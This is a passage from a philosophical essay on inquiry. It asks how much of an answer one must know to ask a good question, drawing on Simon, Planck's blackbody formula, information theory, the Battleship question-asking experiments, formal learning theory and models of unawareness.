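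So Simon's reply to Polanyi does not depend on whether P equals NP. The 81 failed attempts to factor 8,051 are enough to show that a person can have a test for an answer without knowing the answer.

### Problems that begin without a test

Polanyi's other objection is harder to dismiss, because many problems are less clear than factoring. Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six features of a well structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The others include the solver being able to represent the possible moves and their effects, and all this taking a practical amount of computation.

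Designing a house has almost none of these features. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, but at the start nobody could write a test that separates good designs from bad. How does the architect know what she is looking for?

Simon answers that the architect assembles the test as she works. The words "design a house" remind her that she will need a floor plan, a structure and utilities. Thinking about utilities reminds her of heating, and her memory or a handbook supplies a requirement, such as keeping the rooms at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside, which gives her a fairly definite problem. At almost any moment she is working on a well-structured problem, even though the project as a whole is not well structured.

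The solution to one part may spoil another, the architect may forget a requirement she satisfied earlier, and some requirements may never come to mind. The finished design then passes every test she thinks of but fails others. Simon remarks that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though Wright presumably did not intend this. The British navy reduced this risk by consulting some fourteen departments on each new battleship. Specialists in guns, engines or signals each brought their own requirements, and they met to agree on a compromise when these conflicted.

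A chess player has almost the opposite difficulty. The best move in a given position has a precise definition, but applying it could require checking more continuations than anyone can compute. Players and programs therefore use a rougher test, such as whether a move wins material or improves the position, and a move can pass this test and still lose the game. A system with limited computing capacity can thus know what would count as an answer without being able to recognise one.

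Simon concludes that no sharp boundary separates well structured problems from ill structured ones, and that solving the latter requires no special kind of thinking. He makes a good case for architects, who have a large stock of requirements to draw on. Meno's search for virtue is more difficult, because neither his memory nor any handbook contains the missing test. Simon does allow that a system can learn from its surroundings, as when a robot finds that the world differs from its internal model and revises the model. But people who are mistaken about virtue get less reliable feedback than a robot that hits a wall.

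Polanyi could also ask how the architect knows which memories are relevant. She probably could not explain why the word "utilities" made her think of heating. Simon would reply that she has learned to respond to certain cues, and that a program can do the same. I think both could be right, because Polanyi is interested in what the knower can say, while Simon is interested in what a mechanism needs. The architect's knowledge may be tacit for her even if a psychologist could spell it out.

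### How scientists and programs find problems

None of this explains where problems come from. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) suggests that one way to find a problem is to try to solve a different one and be surprised. He compares this to finding gold by noticing a yellow gleam in the rock while picking wildflowers on a mountain.

His own example is from 1935, when he was a student looking into how Milwaukee divided its playground budget between maintenance and activity leaders. Economics had taught him to expect the city to split the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit. He found no sign that anyone was thinking this way, and he could not see how they might, because nobody knew how to weigh better leaders against tidier playgrounds. This led him to ask how people decide when they cannot make the calculation that economic theory requires.

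Simon did not know most of the answer. He soon found a small part of it, that officials favoured whatever their own department was responsible for, but he worked on the wider question for the next 52 years. He did need some economics to ask it, because without that training, he says, the officials' behaviour would have seemed entirely natural. This is good evidence for the modest claim, and the knowledge he needed was a theory that turned out not to fit the case.

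Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built a program called KEKADA that works in a similar way. It simulates the research strategy of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered how the body makes urea. The program generates expectations about experiments, marks a result as surprising when it violates them, and then searches for an explanation. KEKADA finds new things to investigate by following rules, which counts against Polanyi's view that no rules can account for how an inquiry starts.

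The evidence is limited, however. Simon reconstructed his own discovery half a century later, and he admits that he had not worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to repeat it. A program that reacts to violated expectations must first have expectations, and KEKADA started with roughly the knowledge that Krebs had.

Simon's other story is about a pattern in word counts. About half of the different words in a book occur exactly once, a sixth of them exactly twice and a twelfth exactly three times. He may have come across such data as early as 1936, and he was still puzzling over it in 1954, when he noticed that the formula 1/(i(i + 1)) gives the correct fraction for words that occur i times. For i = 1, 2 and 3 it gives 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Because he knew the fractions, he could have checked any formula against them years before he found one that fit. He then had a new problem, which was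 to explain why books should follow the formula.

### Blackbody radiation from 1859 to 1900

Downes points out in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that some philosophers of science took up Simon's ideas about problem solving. One of them, Thomas Nickles, proposed that a problem consists of all the constraints on its solution plus the demand that someone find it. A constraint is any condition the solution must meet. This gives a neat answer to Meno, because a person can know all the constraints, and so know the problem, without knowing what satisfies them.

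Nickles (1978), in *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, applies this approach to the physics of blackbody radiation. A blackbody is an object that absorbs all the radiation that reaches it. When it is hot it also glows, and physicists wanted to know how the energy of the glow is spread over different frequencies. Over 41 years they learned more and more about what the formula had to look like. In modern notation, with u for the energy at frequency ν and temperature T, the main constraints were these:

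| Year | Physicists | Constraint on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1859 | Kirchhoff | u depends only on ν and T, and not on what the body is made of |
| 1879 and 1884 | Stefan, then Boltzmann | The total energy over all frequencies is proportional to T⁴ |
| 1893–94 | Wien | u = ν³ f(ν/T), where f is some unknown function |
| 1900 | Lummer and Pringsheim, Rubens and Kurlbaum | At low frequencies, u becomes proportional to T |

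Wien's constraint was especially valuable because it reduced an unknown function of two quantities, frequency and temperature, to an unknown function of their ratio. It also implies the T⁴ law. With x = ν/T, integrating ν³ f(ν/T) over all frequencies gives T⁴ times the integral of x³ f(x), which is a constant.

In 1896 Wien proposed a complete formula, u = aν³e^(−bν/T), where a and b are constants. It agreed with the measurements at the time, but the low-frequency experiments of 1900 contradicted it. In October of that year Max Planck suggested a small change:

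u = aν³ / (e^(bν/T) − 1)

When ν/T is large, the −1 hardly matters and the formula is almost the same as Wien's. When ν/T is small, e^(bν/T) − 1 is close to bν/T, so u is close to aν²T/b, which is proportional to T, as the new measurements required. Planck's formula satisfied all the constraints and is still the accepted one.

Planck did not yet know why his formula worked. Two months later he derived it by dividing energy into units proportional to frequency. Physicists now regard this derivation as the beginning of quantum theory, although the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that Planck did not at first take the units to be physically real. Nothing in the table suggests such units. Most physicists also assumed that energy varies continuously, so they were working under an unstated constraint that was false.

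This history creates a difficulty for Nickles's account. If a problem is its constraints plus a demand, then Kirchhoff and Planck had different problems, because Planck's had more constraints. Yet it is natural to say that Planck solved the problem Kirchhoff posed. A defender of Nickles could reply that a problem includes constraints that nobody has discovered yet. In that case the problem was the same throughout, but Kirchhoff knew only a small part of it. Either way, Kirchhoff could ask his question while knowing very few of the constraints.

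### Hintikka's rule

Before Kirchhoff asked for the formula, he argued that a single formula had to hold for every blackbody, whatever its material. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka made this order a rule in his model of inquiry. He treated inquiry as a game in which the inquirer can either draw a conclusion from what she already has or put a question to a source of answers, such as a witness or an experiment. She may ask a question only once she has established its presupposition. For instance, she must establish that somebody wrote a letter before she asks who wrote it.

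This is similar to Willard-Kyle's norm, and it still allows inquiry to start. Establishing a presupposition is itself inquiry, but some questions presuppose almost nothing. "Did Russell quit smoking?" presupposes only that he did or he didn't, which is a truth of logic. Gertrude may therefore ask this question first, and ask why he quit only if the answer is yes. She still needs the concepts of smoking and quitting, so the modest claim holds, but she doesn't need any part of the answer.

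Hintikka also distinguished the rules that determine which questions are allowed from the strategy of choosing good ones. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can make legal moves and lose every game, and an inquirer can likewise ask only permissible questions and learn nothing useful. Hintikka thought no mechanical procedure could always pick the best next question.

A favourite example of his was Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Anyone could have asked whether the stable dog barked, but Sherlock Holmes saw that the answer mattered because a dog that kept quiet probably knew the thief. A detective can work this out before he learns what the dog did, by considering what each possible answer would show. Choosing a good question can therefore take a lot of background knowledge without requiring any knowledge of which answer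 is correct.

### Whether the constraints are most of the answer

A defender of the strong claim could accept nearly all of this and still say that a full set of constraints is already most of the answer. In the factoring example, the constraints even seem to be the whole answer, because only one pair of whole numbers greater than 1 has the product 8,051. A mind with unlimited computation would know the factors as soon as it understood the question.

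But this is equally true of a 600-digit product that nobody can factor. If everyone who reads such a number already has the answer, then "having the answer" no longer means anything useful to a system with limited time and computing power. The reader is in the same position as the finder of the letter with the samples still in her drawer, except that the remaining work could take a billion years.

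Simon agrees that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into giving it structure, but he repeats an objection that he and Allen Newell had made earlier to the suspicion that the rest is routine. If structuring were all of the work, a person given several similar problems in a row would find only the first to be a problem. Someone who has just factored 8,051 knows exactly how to set up the same question about 8,633, but she still has to find the factors.

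The blackbody case gives the strong claim its best support, but only near the end of the search. By the autumn of 1900 the constraints still allowed infinitely many formulas, but few simple ones, and Planck presented his within weeks of the new measurements. By then he arguably had most of the answer, if the answer is the formula and not the explanation. Kirchhoff did not have most of it in 1859. He knew how to test an answer, since a correct formula would have to match the measured energy at every frequency and temperature, but nobody could measure well enough to apply that test until the 1890s. His question was still a good one, and it led physicists to spend the next four decades finding the other constraints.

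## Measuring how much of the answer a question uses

Planck seems to have had most of the formula he was looking for by the autumn of 1900, but nobody can say whether he had 60% of it or 90%. The case of the unsigned letter is easier because the finder can list the possible answers and say how probable she thinks each one is. These probabilities are called her prior. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, uses a prior to measure how much of an answer someone has and how much a question would add.

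### Uncertainty in bits

In 1948 the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon defined a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For possible answers with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

and its unit is the bit. When all n answers are equally likely, this comes to log₂ n, so doubling the number of candidates adds one bit. If the finder thinks that each of the eight people is equally likely to have written the letter, her entropy is 3 bits. If she knows who wrote it, her entropy is 0.

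A finder who is nearly certain it was Clara might give Clara a probability of 93% and each of the other seven 1%. The finder's entropy is then about 0.56 bits. She has eliminated 2.44 of the original 3 bits, or 81%, so by this measure she has most of the answer. The finder who has no idea which of the eight it was has none of the answer, and she also asks a good question.

A defender of the strong claim would point out that even she has narrowed the field from everybody alive to eight. Picking out one of 8 billion people takes 32.9 bits, and getting down to eight takes 29.9 of them, or 91%. But somebody with no list, and so none of the 32.9 bits, can still ask which of the 8 billion wrote the letter. That question may be harder to answer, but it is a good one if there is some way to find out. So it takes a lot of knowledge to ask a question with a short list of possible answers, but a good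 question doesn't always need a short list.

### What a question is worth before anyone replies

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to measure how much information an experiment is expected to provide. The same measure, called expected information gain, works for questions. It is the questioner's entropy, or uncertainty, before she asks, minus her average entropy afterwards, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

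If Anna is one of eight equally likely people, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The reply to "Was it Anna?" is yes with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty, and no with probability 7/8, which leaves seven people and log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the question provides an average of 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits of information.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Expected information gain |
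|---|---|---|
| "Was it Anna?" | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| "Was it Anna or Ben?" | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| "Was it one of the first four on the list?" | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "Who wrote it?" | (eight possible replies) | 3 bits |

Someone who works down a list of eight names one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average, while someone who halves the list each time needs exactly three. With 1,024 names, the first method takes about 512 questions on average and the second takes ten.

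A truthful yes-or-no reply gives at most 1 bit of information on average, and it gives the full bit when the asker thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If she is already sure what the reply will be, it gives her no information. The finder who is 93% sure about Clara gains only 0.37 bits on average by asking "Was it Clara?" This is a problem for the strong claim, because by this measure the best yes-or-no questions are those whose answers the asker can least predict.

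She does have to know something to find questions that divide the list in half. Comparing the letter with a handwriting sample from her drawer can only check one name at a time. To do better, she needs a fact that splits the group, such as that four of the eight are left-handed, and some sign in the letter of which hand the writer used. This is knowledge about the possible answers, and she can have it without favoring any of them.

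Expected information gain also omits two things that make a question good: whether somebody can answer it, which the measure assumes, and whether the answer matters. Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

### What a wrong prior costs

The measure requires a prior, and the finder's prior may be wrong. Suppose only four people could have written the letter, and Anna writes half of such letters, Ben a quarter, and Clara and Dora an eighth each. The entropy is 1.75 bits. Someone who knows these proportions should ask about Anna first, then Ben, then Clara. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, the lowest possible with yes-or-no questions.

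Other questioners do worse, because they plan for the wrong proportions:

| Prior for Anna, Ben, Clara and Dora | First question | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (correct) | "Was it Anna?" | 1.75 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | "Was it Anna or Ben?" | 2 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | "Was it Dora?" | 2.625 |

Relative entropy measures the loss. It is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all the possible answers, where p is the true probability of each answer and q is the probability the questioner assigns to it. For the questioner who assumes equal chances, that is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × (−1) + 1/8 × (−1) = 0.25 bits, which equals the extra quarter of a question she needs. The match is exact because all the probabilities here are powers of one half. With other numbers it is approximate. The textbook section *Reference posterior distributions* credits this kind of measure to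 Kullback and Leibler in 1951 and presents Lindley's as a development of it. Expected information gain is the average relative entropy between what the questioner believes after the reply and what she believed before. On the list of eight, a "yes" to "Was it Anna?" gives 3 bits and a "no" only 0.19, and these average out at the same 0.54 bits.

The questioner with the correct prior asks the best possible questions, but she has only an eighth of the answer when she starts. Someone who knew nothing about the four people would have an entropy of 2 bits, and hers is 1.75. That difference saves her a quarter of a question on average.

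The last row of the table describes someone who has the proportions backwards. She feels as well informed as the questioner in the first row, but she needs more questions than somebody who assumes nothing. The boy in the *Meno* was in a similar position when he was sure that the side had to be four feet long. If a questioner gives the real writer a probability of zero, the relative entropy is infinite, and she may never ask about that person at all. (A possibility that she has never thought of creates a further problem, since she cannot give it any probability.)

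### Singling out one candidate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, makes the best quantitative case for the strong claim in his essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). The essay discusses the eclipse expeditions that Arthur Eddington led in 1919 to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his theory, he reportedly said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this was less arrogant than it sounds.

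Suppose there are 100 million possible theories and one of them is true. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in a theory's favour. A test that a false theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing is worth about 20 bits, but about a hundred false theories will still pass it. Raising the true theory to even odds takes about 27 bits. Einstein must already have had about that much evidence when the equations first occurred to him, or he would have been thinking about the wrong equations. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to make his theory 55% likely, so Yudkowsky concludes that he probably had much more than that.

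The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,024 equally likely candidates. Each starts with odds of 1 to 1,023, so it takes ten doublings to bring one of them to even odds. Another 6.6 doublings raise its probability to 99%. Most of the evidence therefore goes into getting a candidate as far as a coin toss, and the share increases with the number of candidates:

| Equally likely candidates | Bits to reach even odds | Further bits to reach 99% | Share used by even odds |
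|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 30% |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 60% |
| 100 million | 26.6 | 6.6 | 80% |

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the essay that most theorists think they are right but are wrong, so Einstein may have just been lucky. Another commenter cited William Thomson's 1867 theory that atoms are vortices in an ether, which appealed to physicists for over twenty years before they lost confidence in it. Yudkowsky replied that if theorists were guessing blindly, there would be quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even with ten wrong theories for each right one, the people who guess right must have had a great deal of evidence.

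Both have a point. Suppose that physics up to 1915 had cut 100 million theories down to ten, and that ten physicists each backed a different one. Each would have about 23 of the 27 bits, and all might feel equally sure, but the one who was right would be right by luck. In that case Einstein did have most of the evidence when he wrote down his equations, as Yudkowsky says, but he wasn't entitled to his confidence.

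A third commenter lists four conditions that together determine Einstein's equations except for one adjustable number. The equations must hold in every coordinate system, conserve energy and momentum locally, involve only the flow of energy and momentum and the curvature of spacetime, and agree with Newton's theory in ordinary cases. These conditions are constraints in Nickles's sense, and they made up most of the answer. Einstein still took about ten years to get from his early ideas to the equations. Counting bits doesn't measure this work, or the work of factoring 8,051, because it assumes that a person has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows.

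Yudkowsky's argument applies to some questions but not others. Suppose any of 1,024 people could have written the letter, and the finder has no evidence about any of them. "Was it Clara?" is then a poor question, with an expected information gain of 0.011 bits, because nothing she knows justifies picking Clara. After ten bits of evidence pointing to Clara, the same question has an expected gain of one bit. "Which of them wrote it?" has an expected gain of 10 bits before she has any evidence, and it doesn't require her to pick anyone out.

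The finder's evidence about Clara also reduces her uncertainty less than it seems to. If Clara stands at 50% and the other 1,023 people share the remaining 50% equally, the finder's entropy has fallen from 10 bits to 6. Raising Clara to 50% took ten bits of evidence, but the finder still lacks more than half of the answer, because if it wasn't Clara, the finder is almost back where she began.

Scientists have to look for a candidate answer before they can test it. The question "Which law describes gravity?" guided that search, as Kirchhoff's question guided the search for the blackbody formula. A defender of the strong claim could still say that scientists rarely get to ask "Which one?", because observing an eclipse can't reveal the law of gravity and can only test predictions that somebody has already made. This is a fair description of many experiments, and in those cases a good question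 may well need a candidate that already has strong support.

### Making up good questions and recognising them

Most people never calculate the value of a question. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) studied how good their questions are, using a version of the game Battleship. A grid of 36 squares hides three ships of different colours, each one square wide and two to four squares long. The ships can be arranged in 1.6 million ways, too many for a person to go through but few enough for a computer.

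In the first experiment, 40 people each saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question per board. The answer had to be a single word, number or location, so they could ask "Where is one tile of the red ship?" but not "Where is the red ship?" Of the 720 questions, 605 were usable. The researchers wrote each of these as a small computer program that worked out the correct answer for any arrangement of ships, so they could calculate the question's expected information gain exactly.

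The participants did well in some ways. Just 13% of their questions were about the contents of a single square, the only kind of move in the ordinary game. The rest were about things like the length of a ship, its direction, or whether two ships touched, and these were worth 1.26 bits on average, compared with 0.75 for questions about single squares. Only 19 questions were worth nothing because the board already gave the answer. When the researchers randomly moved the questions to other boards, the questions' average value fell, so people were adapting their questions to the situation.

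However, they seldom asked the best questions. On all 18 boards, the most common level of question quality was well below the top. The correlation between how informative a question was and how many people asked it averaged only 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On one board, four people asked a clever question that the researchers had not thought of. They asked for the location of the top left part of the purple ship, which can also reveal the ship's direction and length.

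In the second experiment, another 45 people saw the same boards, but instead of inventing questions, they ranked six from the first experiment for each board from best to worst. The correlation with expected information gain was 0.89, while the correlation with how often people had come up with the questions was −0.04. In a third experiment, 41 people received the reply to their top choice and could win money by guessing the colours of the remaining squares. The correlation with expected information gain was 0.87.

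Everyone in these experiments knew the rules and saw the same squares, so the people who ranked questions knew no more about where the ships were than the people who wrote them. In Simon's terms, people had a good test for questions but a weak generator. They could recognize good questions but had trouble coming up with them. The strong claim that asking a good question requires knowing much of the answer doesn't explain this, because both groups had the same knowledge.

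The contrast may slightly overstate the skill of the people who did the ranking. The researchers chose the six questions to differ widely in quality and popularity, and ordering six such questions is easier than noticing that a better one is missing. On one board, where nobody had written a very good question, the rankings in the second experiment hardly matched the calculated values. Poor motivation is a less likely explanation of the gap, since participants earned nothing extra for asking better questions in the first experiment or for ranking them well in the second.

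Rothe and colleagues suggest that people search through possible questions and stop when they find one that seems good enough. That would be sensible for a bounded system. Finding the very best question would mean considering every question, every reply to it and every arrangement of the ships, and there is no limit to the number of questions. (Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, have since adapted the game for language models.)

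The researchers also tried a second measure, based on how many squares an answer would help someone colour in correctly. The two measures often agree, but learning that the red ship is three squares long, for example, rules out many arrangements and yet helps little with the colouring if nobody knows where the ship is. The second measure predicted individual choices better than the first for 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third. So people seem to care about what they will do with an answer as well as how much it tells them, which fits the requirement that the answer to a good question should matter.

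### Settling on the truth without knowing it

The Battleship players could have checked any answer by uncovering the board. Meno worried about inquiries with no such check, where he might find the answer without recognizing it. In 1992 the philosophers Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly responded to this worry with formal learning theory, which studies the methods that lead from observations to true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces the approach to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s.

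The theory describes inquiry in terms of discovery problems, each consisting of a set of mutually exclusive hypotheses and background knowledge about what the inquirer might observe. The hypotheses closely resemble a question's possible answers, and the background knowledge closely resembles its presuppositions. A method is a rule that selects a hypothesis based on the observations so far. It is reliable if it eventually selects the true hypothesis and never changes that selection, whatever the inquirer observes within the limits of her background knowledge.

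Suppose an ornithologist will observe an endless series of swans, one after another. She knows that one of two hypotheses is true:

1. All but a finite number of the swans are black.
2. All but a finite number of the swans are white.

No amount of evidence can rule out either hypothesis. Even if she sees a million white swans, they could all be exceptions, and every later swan could be black. So she cannot simply choose a hypothesis and keep it until the evidence contradicts it.

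The encyclopedia gives a method that does work. She first supposes that the swans are black, with exceptions. If more than 70% of the swans she has seen are white, she changes her mind, and she changes back if more than 70% are black. Suppose the first 100 swans are black and the rest are white. After 233 white swans, 69.97% are white, and she still has the wrong hypothesis. The 234th brings the proportion to 70.06%, and she switches to the right one. From then on the proportion of white swans only rises, so she never switches back. She eventually settles on the right hypothesis whatever order the swans come in, because at some point the exceptions run out and every later swan is the other colour.

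After 334 swans, she has the right answer and will never abandon it, but she cannot know this, because as far as she can tell the next thousand swans could be black. The encyclopedia borrows a phrase from the philosopher William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

This is a good reply to Meno's second worry. He assumed that an inquirer who cannot recognise the answer cannot find it, but the ornithologist does find it. She knows what would count as an answer, since she can state both hypotheses, so the basic form of the recognition claim still holds. But she never has a recognition test. She has no idea at the start which hypothesis is true, and the method works equally well whichever one she begins with.

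Waiting for certainty can prevent an inquirer from finding the answer. If she wanted to know whether all ravens are black, one white raven would settle it, but no number of black ones would. If she refuses to generalise, she will never say that all ravens are black, even if they are. Someone who says so after seeing the first black raven, and takes it back if a white one turns up, will eventually be right.

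Some problems have no reliable method. Kelly and Glymour's *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (published online in 2022) uses learning theory to work out exactly when inquiry can eventually answer each clear question, under two standards of convergence.

The main weakness of the reply is that "eventually" could be a very long time. The ornithologist's method puts no limit on how many swans she will need to see, and a bounded system can see only a limited number. If she guessed at random her whole life and somebody then took over her records and followed the 70% rule, the two of them together would still count as reliable. Such a guarantee is more useful for ruling out hopeless methods than for deciding what to believe today.

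It also depends on the background knowledge being true. If black and white swans alternated forever, both hypotheses would be false, and the ornithologist following the 70% rule would hold one of them permanently. She might notice that the proportions stayed near half and half, but she could not use the method to find a hypothesis missing from her list.

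## Questions for which the asker lacks the concepts

The ornithologist could not cope with alternating swans because the truth was missing from her list of hypotheses. The finder of the letter could have the same trouble. If it was written by a woman called Edith, whom the finder has never heard of, the finder cannot identify the writer by reasoning about the eight names on her list. But she can prepare for this by adding a ninth entry, "somebody else", with a probability of, say, 5%.

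Suppose someone from a society without writing picks up the letter. He may wonder what the marks are, but he cannot ask who wrote them, and he cannot give "Clara wrote it" any probability. This is unawareness, which means lacking a possibility altogether rather than being uncertain whether it holds. If the modest claim is true, he has to learn something before he can ask, but it is less clear how much, and whether it must include the concepts that appear in the answer.

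### Asking without a candidate answer

From the early 1960s, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger studied what people lack when they ask for an explanation. Wilholt (2020) retells Bromberger's story of two prisoners who escape by digging tunnels in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*. Tom's jailers find his tunnel and tools but can't think of any way he could have removed the dirt. John's jailers see that he could have dropped it into a moat or onto a garden, but they don't know which. Both groups ask how the prisoner got rid of the dirt, but Tom's jailers are more deeply ignorant. Bromberger called their condition a p-predicament, meaning that they think the question has a right answer but see decisive objections to every answer they can think of.

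Tom's jailers ask a good question without having a single candidate answer. They still know roughly what would count as one, since it has to explain how a lot of earth could end up somewhere the guards would not notice. The question therefore has an answer space, even though the jailers cannot list what is in it.

In what Bromberger called a b-predicament, the question has a correct answer that the person cannot conceive. Wilholt's example is the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's theory predicted. The excess was about 38 arcseconds, or a hundredth of a degree, per century. He suspected that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, which was reasonable, because he had helped to find Neptune with the same kind of argument. He had a candidate answer, so he did not feel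 at a loss. The correct answer was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915 and which nobody in 1859 could have thought of.

Le Verrier needed the concepts of an orbit and a gravitational force to ask his question, as well as a theory that made the wrong prediction. He did not need the concept of curved spacetime, which was part of the answer. So the modest claim should cover only the concepts in the question.

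If somebody had handed Le Verrier Einstein's formula for the extra movement in each of Mercury's orbits, he could even have applied a sort of recognition test. The formula uses only the speed of light, the strength of the Sun's gravity, and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit, all of which astronomers had measured by 1859. It gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. Le Verrier could have seen that this came close to his own figure without having any idea why the formula should be true.

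### Questions that appear and disappear

People cannot ask some other questions at all, because they lack the concepts. In *The problem of future knowledge*, the philosopher Rescher (2012) points out that scientists in antiquity could not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them what it was. A half-life is the time it takes for half of a radioactive sample to decay, so the question requires the concept of radioactivity, which dates from the 1890s, and knowledge of californium, which chemists first made in 1950.

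Rescher explains in *Question Dynamics* that such questions become available when the answer to an earlier question supplies their presupposition. In line with Hintikka's rule, chemists had to establish that californium existed before they could ask how fast it decays. They then learned that the question was still slightly wrong, because different forms of californium decay at very different rates. Half of a sample of californium-252 decays in under three years, while half of a sample of californium-251 takes about 900.

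Rescher's other example is a sword, which the ancients could handle without knowing that it contained carbon. A smith could have asked why one blade was harder than another, and often the answer was that it contained more carbon, but he could not have asked how much carbon each contained. The same unknown fact can therefore answer one question that a person can ask and another that he cannot. This fits Wilholt's view that the ignorance people are aware of is best thought of as a set of questions rather than a set of unknown facts.

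New knowledge can also remove questions. Ancient and medieval physicians, who believed that four bodily fluids governed health, could ask why yellow bile causes warm diseases and phlegm causes cold ones. Wilholt observes that we understand this question and cannot answer it, yet we do not count that as ignorance, because it has no correct answer. People stopped asking it when medicine abandoned the theory it presupposed. A physician who puzzled over yellow bile may have felt just like an astronomer who puzzled over Mercury. Only the astronomer's question had an answer, but neither of them could have found out whether his own question had one by examining his state of mind.

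Sometimes what the asker knows, or thinks he knows, keeps him from asking a question. Wilholt imagines an Aristotelian astronomer, who believes that heavenly bodies naturally move in circles. To him, asking what force keeps the planets in their orbits makes as little sense as asking a modern physicist what force keeps a baseball moving after it leaves the pitcher's hand. The astronomer may also believe that mayflies have four legs, as one of Aristotle's books states. He could correct that by looking at a mayfly, but to ask about the force he would have to give up much of his physics. He knows a great deal that is relevant to the planets, so the modest claim, if true, gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for asking a good question.

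Rescher also concludes that a body of science could answer every question it allows people to raise and still be poor, because it allows them to raise so few. This seems right, and it means that running out of questions is not good evidence of knowing the answers. But I think he goes too far when he adds that most questions in present-day science could not have been raised a generation ago. For example, Wilholt says he does not know why ice stays slippery far below its melting point, and physicists were already investigating slippery ice in the nineteenth century.

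### Darwin and the theories nobody thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford thinks Le Verrier's case is typical. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to the theories they held. According to Votsis's summary of the argument in a review of Stanford's book, the evidence of the day supported these alternatives roughly as well as the accepted theories.

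This matters because scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals. The method works only if the true theory is among those they consider. Similarly, if the finder clears seven of her eight suspects, she has a strong case against the eighth, unless someone she hadn't considered, such as Edith, wrote the letter.

One of Stanford's cases is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin suggested in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the matching parts of the offspring. On this theory, a mother's nose helps to cause her daughter's nose. Darwin did not consider that the two noses might have a common cause in hereditary material passed down the generations, as they do in modern genetics. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, because although their theories are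 more successful than Darwin's, they are no better than he was at thinking of every possibility.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, replies that the argument combines two older ones, that evidence can fit more than one theory and that scientists have given up many theories they once accepted. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, answers that the new argument goes further than the older ones by explaining why science falls short when it does.

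*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* replies that history provides no evidence of missing theories in any particular field. Darwin's oversight shows little about whether chemists today have overlooked an alternative to the theory that water is H₂O. This is fair, but chemists still have to show that they probably haven't overlooked one, as the paper accepts. The example of Darwin is also weaker than it looks, because he presented pangenesis as a provisional hypothesis and did not claim to have eliminated every rival.

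Darwin asked an excellent question when he asked how offspring come to resemble their parents, though the right kind of answer was not among those he considered. His case is evidence against the strong claim that asking a good question requires knowing much of the answer.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists want to model unawareness because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions a man who plans a house and never considers that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He does not know about the regulations and is unaware that he lacks this knowledge. The example comes from the economist Hart, who made this mistake with his own house.

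A standard model of knowledge begins with a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with this model using the example of Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson, who spends a night in a house with a dog and a cat. The dog barks at human intruders, and the cat howls at dogs.

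| What happens | What Watson hears | What Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A human breaks in | A bark | A human broke in |
| A dog gets in | A howl | A dog got in |
| Nobody gets in | Nothing | Any of the three |

On a quiet night, Holmes would conclude that nobody got in, but Watson concludes nothing from the silence. He does not know that a human broke in. He also does not know that he doesn't know this, because he cannot rule out the first row, in which he would know. The same holds at every further level, so he appears to be unaware of the human intruder.

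But in the model, an event is just the set of states in which it holds. Watson is unaware of the human intruder exactly when nobody gets in, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "nobody got in" are the same event. In all three rows, he doesn't know that nobody got in, so he always knows that he doesn't know it. That makes him aware of the possibility that nobody got in and, since the events are the same, of the possibility that he is unaware of the human intruder. This is absurd, because a person may suspect that he is overlooking something, but he can't have in mind exactly what it is.

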